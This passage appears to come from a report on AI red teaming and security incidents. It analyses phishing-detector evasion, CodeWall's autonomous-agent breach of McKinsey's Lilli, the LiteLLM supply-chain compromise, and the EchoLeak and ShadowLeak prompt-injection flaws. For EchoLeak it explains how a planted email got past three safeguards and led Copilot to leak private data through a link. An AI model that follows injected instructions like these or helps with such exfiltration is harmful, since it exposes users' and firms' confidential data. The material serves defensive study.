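### Would a single standard help?

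Tests can differ for good reasons. A chatbot for schoolchildren, a coding agent and the email assistant have different users, permissions and likely attackers. A compulsory list of attacks could lead companies to test only for those attacks, and the keyword lists in China show that this can happen.

Feffer and colleagues recognise that detailed instructions steer testers towards problems someone has already thought of, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use.

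However, some of the variation is due more to the testers than to the systems. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their interviewees treated red teaming as a search through possible prompts and judged it by measures such as success rate and coverage. The other two, who had worked on language processing, treated it as detecting bad content and measured it against labelled examples. Teams using these two approaches could test the same chatbot and produce reports that can't be compared.

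A common reporting standard would deal with this without prescribing the attacks. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for before, during and after a test. It covers the version under test, the threat model, the testers' access and resources, how much risk the owner will accept, and who is responsible for repairs. They propose to refine the list through further research, so it is still an unproven starting point. The team behind the email assistant could use the list and still choose its own attacks, but the team would have to name the person who will fix each flaw and say how it will check that the repair works.

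## Incidents and disclosed flaws

Few of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' first survey described an attack on machine learning. Public records of such attacks are also scarce. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022, "evasion" matched only two of its more than 1,600 reports, and "adversarial machine learning" matched only six. They therefore also looked for attacks in a security company's logs.

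### What real attackers do

The company's detector uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, fake websites that imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. Each page gets a phishing score, and human analysts check the pages whose scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low. In July 2022 there were 9,174 such pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

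The attackers' methods were simple. They restyled the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On other pages, they left out the name or the logo. Many published attacks instead use a model's gradients, which show how each small change to an image would affect the result. Apruzzese and colleagues think these attackers probably did not use gradients, but admit that only the attackers could confirm it.

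The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a low score and never reached the analysts, so the pages the detector allowed could include skilful gradient-based attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that they use only those.

A phishing page that gets past a detector must still fool a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. Most people recognised the clumsiest fakes. Participants saw the most convincing pages first and had only the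 screenshots to judge by, so the averages probably overstate how often people would be fooled in practice.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven published image-based detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They reported a 20.7% drop in performance compared with results on curated datasets. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers could evade the detectors by removing a logo or changing its colour. Some pages escaped detection without any such alteration because the detectors' stored brand images showed outdated logos.

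These tests covered detectors on their own, but a large company usually has other defences too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers at Facebook, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. Adaptive attacks are harder against this system because a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer removed it, and so doesn't know what to change.

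The same paper shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. A lone competitor used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time watching their rivals, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort.

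### Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an AI platform called Lilli to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's research. The security company CodeWall says in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that it aimed an autonomous attack agent at Lilli on 28 February 2026, with no login or inside knowledge. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and change the entire production database.

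The agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points to the software, 22 of which required no login. One had a SQL injection flaw. Lilli's developers had protected the values that users submitted, but not the field names attached to those values. CodeWall says the agent noticed revealing error messages and revised its attempts over 15 rounds until it received real data.

McKinsey confirmed much less, in McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026).

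| Point | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | SQL injection that needed no login | Confirms a vulnerability but not its type |
| The repair | McKinsey closed all the open entry points on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's report | Fixed "within hours" |
| Data | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible | An investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data |
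| System prompts | An attacker could have rewritten them | Not mentioned |
| Speed | Two hours | Not mentioned |

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts of the data can both be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), a commentary by the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data someone accessed and data someone took. CodeWall's totals cover the data its agent could reach. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so readers can't tell how many records the agent retrieved. McKinsey's assurance covers only client data, so it could be true even if the agent read employees' account details.

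The database also held Lilli's system prompts. Anyone who could edit them could have changed the advice that thousands of consultants received, without touching the model or the program's code. CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this claim too sweeping because some companies record changes to their databases. D'Angelo (2026) concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that this was an ordinary software failure that affected the AI.

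The team responsible for the email assistant should therefore find out which people and programs can edit its system prompt. Otherwise, an attacker could change the assistant's instructions after it has passed every test.

OWASP ZAP, a widely used web scanner, did not find the flaw when CodeWall ran it against Lilli. Kiledjian explains that most testing tools focus on the values people submit and neglect field names. A scanner that only sends prompts would probably have missed the flaw too.

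However, the tool that found the flaw was also automated, and it succeeded by reacting to what it found. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI model time, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. If Price is right, human testers missed it too, and the case would support adaptive automation over both conventional scanners and the manual tests McKinsey had bought.

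Caution is warranted because McKinsey has not confirmed Price's description of the earlier tests, which may not have covered the faulty entry point. CodeWall chose how to set up ZAP, and a different configuration might have done better. The company also sells autonomous testing, and it launched with $4 million, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*. Someone reviewing Lilli's source code might also have spotted the unprotected field names without attacking anything.

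It is also doubtful whether this was red teaming, which requires the owner's consent. Price had asked a model to suggest high-profile organisations with public policies for reporting flaws, and it chose McKinsey. Price regards McKinsey's policy as permission to test, but Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli's production systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access as unauthorised.

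### EchoLeak and the boundaries it crossed

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the closest real case to the email assistant. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse it as a chain of failures. The attacker had no account at the victim's company and could only send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. It then followed instructions hidden in the email and put private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

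The data crossed three trust boundaries, each with its own safeguard.

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From a stranger's email to the model's input | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request |
| From the model's output to the employee's screen | A filter that removes outside links | The filter did not recognise one way of writing a link |
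| From the employee's screen to the internet | A rule that allows content only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on |

At the most important point, when the stranger's text and the internal files were both in the model's input, only the model's own judgement kept them apart.

Aim's researchers worked out how to get past each of the three safeguards, then combined the methods in one email. Testers who measured each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would have badly underestimated the risk. If each safeguard independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three, but that calculation assumes the attacker doesn't tailor messages to the safeguards. The same method would also have badly underestimated the risk from the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI combined with hijacking.

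*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw that was reported in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed that July. The attack also began with an email and hid private data in a link, but the user had to click the link. The later discovery suggests that the first fix removed one instance of the weakness, not the whole class of weakness. Sinha and colleagues recommend that reports make this distinction.

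Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. It deployed the complete fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing certain links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers ways to stop Copilot using external messages in some contexts. The second change is probably more durable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but Copilot then can't use information that arrives from outside.

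Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A company that repairs critical flaws first could have given EchoLeak a higher or lower priority depending on which score it used.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft knew of no use against customers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case of an attacker weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. Victims may not be able to detect such an attack, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a planted email make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out private mail. The request carrying the mail came from OpenAI's servers, so it might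 not have appeared in the records of the victim's browser or company computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used Python package that gives programs access to hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched each machine it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

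The attackers probably got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build process, which tests and publishes each release, installed and ran Trivy without specifying a known safe version. Every step of the process ran in a shared environment that also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could obtain them even though it needed only to read the code. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, also says the compromise "apparently" came through Trivy.

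Some common checks could have done little in the time available. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) records the upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's quarantine of the package at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 69 minutes after the upload. The longer figure is therefore more likely to be right.

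FutureSearch noticed the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed a computer. The warning in Python's public vulnerability database, which Openwall reproduces, is dated 16:15, after PyPI had blocked the package. A scanner that checked version numbers against that database would therefore have raised no alarm while people could still install the malicious versions. Comparing the package's hash with the one on PyPI would not have helped either, because the attackers had uploaded the file through the project's own account.

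Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected by the attack because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. The malicious code was never in the project's public source code, so comparing the source with the published package would have exposed it. LiteLLM has since separated its security scans from the publishing step, begun replacing permanent credentials with temporary ones, and set up a group to build threat models. A threat model made before the attack might have identified that the scanner had too much access.

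The email assistant's developers could have installed the malicious package without choosing LiteLLM themselves, because other AI tools install it automatically. They can reduce the risk by pinning every dependency to a specific version and waiting a few days before adopting new releases. Waiting also delays fixes for serious flaws, so urgent security updates need a separate, quicker review.

Attackers have also targeted LiteLLM servers directly. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes what the security company Wiz saw on its honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Intruders ran commands, stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, and some attacks involved prompt injection. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) report a similar mix from Microsoft's investigations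 of exposed AI systems, including attempts to keep access after the first break-in. Most of these aims are also common in attacks on ordinary servers. Honeypots mainly attract people who search the internet for easy targets, so they are unlikely to show how someone would attack a particular company's assistant.

Tools and systems used for testing can create their own risks. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation, according to OpenAI (2026), and showed that test environments also need threat models.

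### Why the public record is incomplete

A disclosed flaw shows that any testing before release did not lead to its repair, but not how many other flaws the testers found and the developers fixed. Suppose testing removes 95 of the 100 flaws in one product and 50 of the 100 in another, and outsiders later report one flaw in each. The public record would be the same for both, although the second product has ten times as many flaws left.

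Whether a flaw becomes public also depends on who finds it. Aim's researchers had good reason to publish EchoLeak. If Microsoft's red team had found it first, the company could have repaired its servers without telling anyone. Published cases therefore show internal testing's failures more often than its successes.

Companies that sell security testing have an incentive to publicise successful break-ins. CodeWall (2026) lists several on its website, including ones at the consulting firm BCG and an AI recruitment company. To judge how capable CodeWall's agent is, a reader would need to know how many targets it failed to enter. Four successes in five attempts would be remarkable, while four in 500 might mean only that the agent got into the weakest companies on a long list. The agent could be useful in either case, but a report that it had found nothing would reassure a customer much more in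 the first.

Product owners could learn more from past incidents by keeping a copy of the vulnerable version. They could then give it to a conventional scanner, an adaptive agent and a human team, each with the same access and time, and count how many of the known flaws each found. The tools would have to predate the disclosure and the people would have to be unaware of it, or the test would measure prior knowledge of the flaws. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws that somebody had already found.
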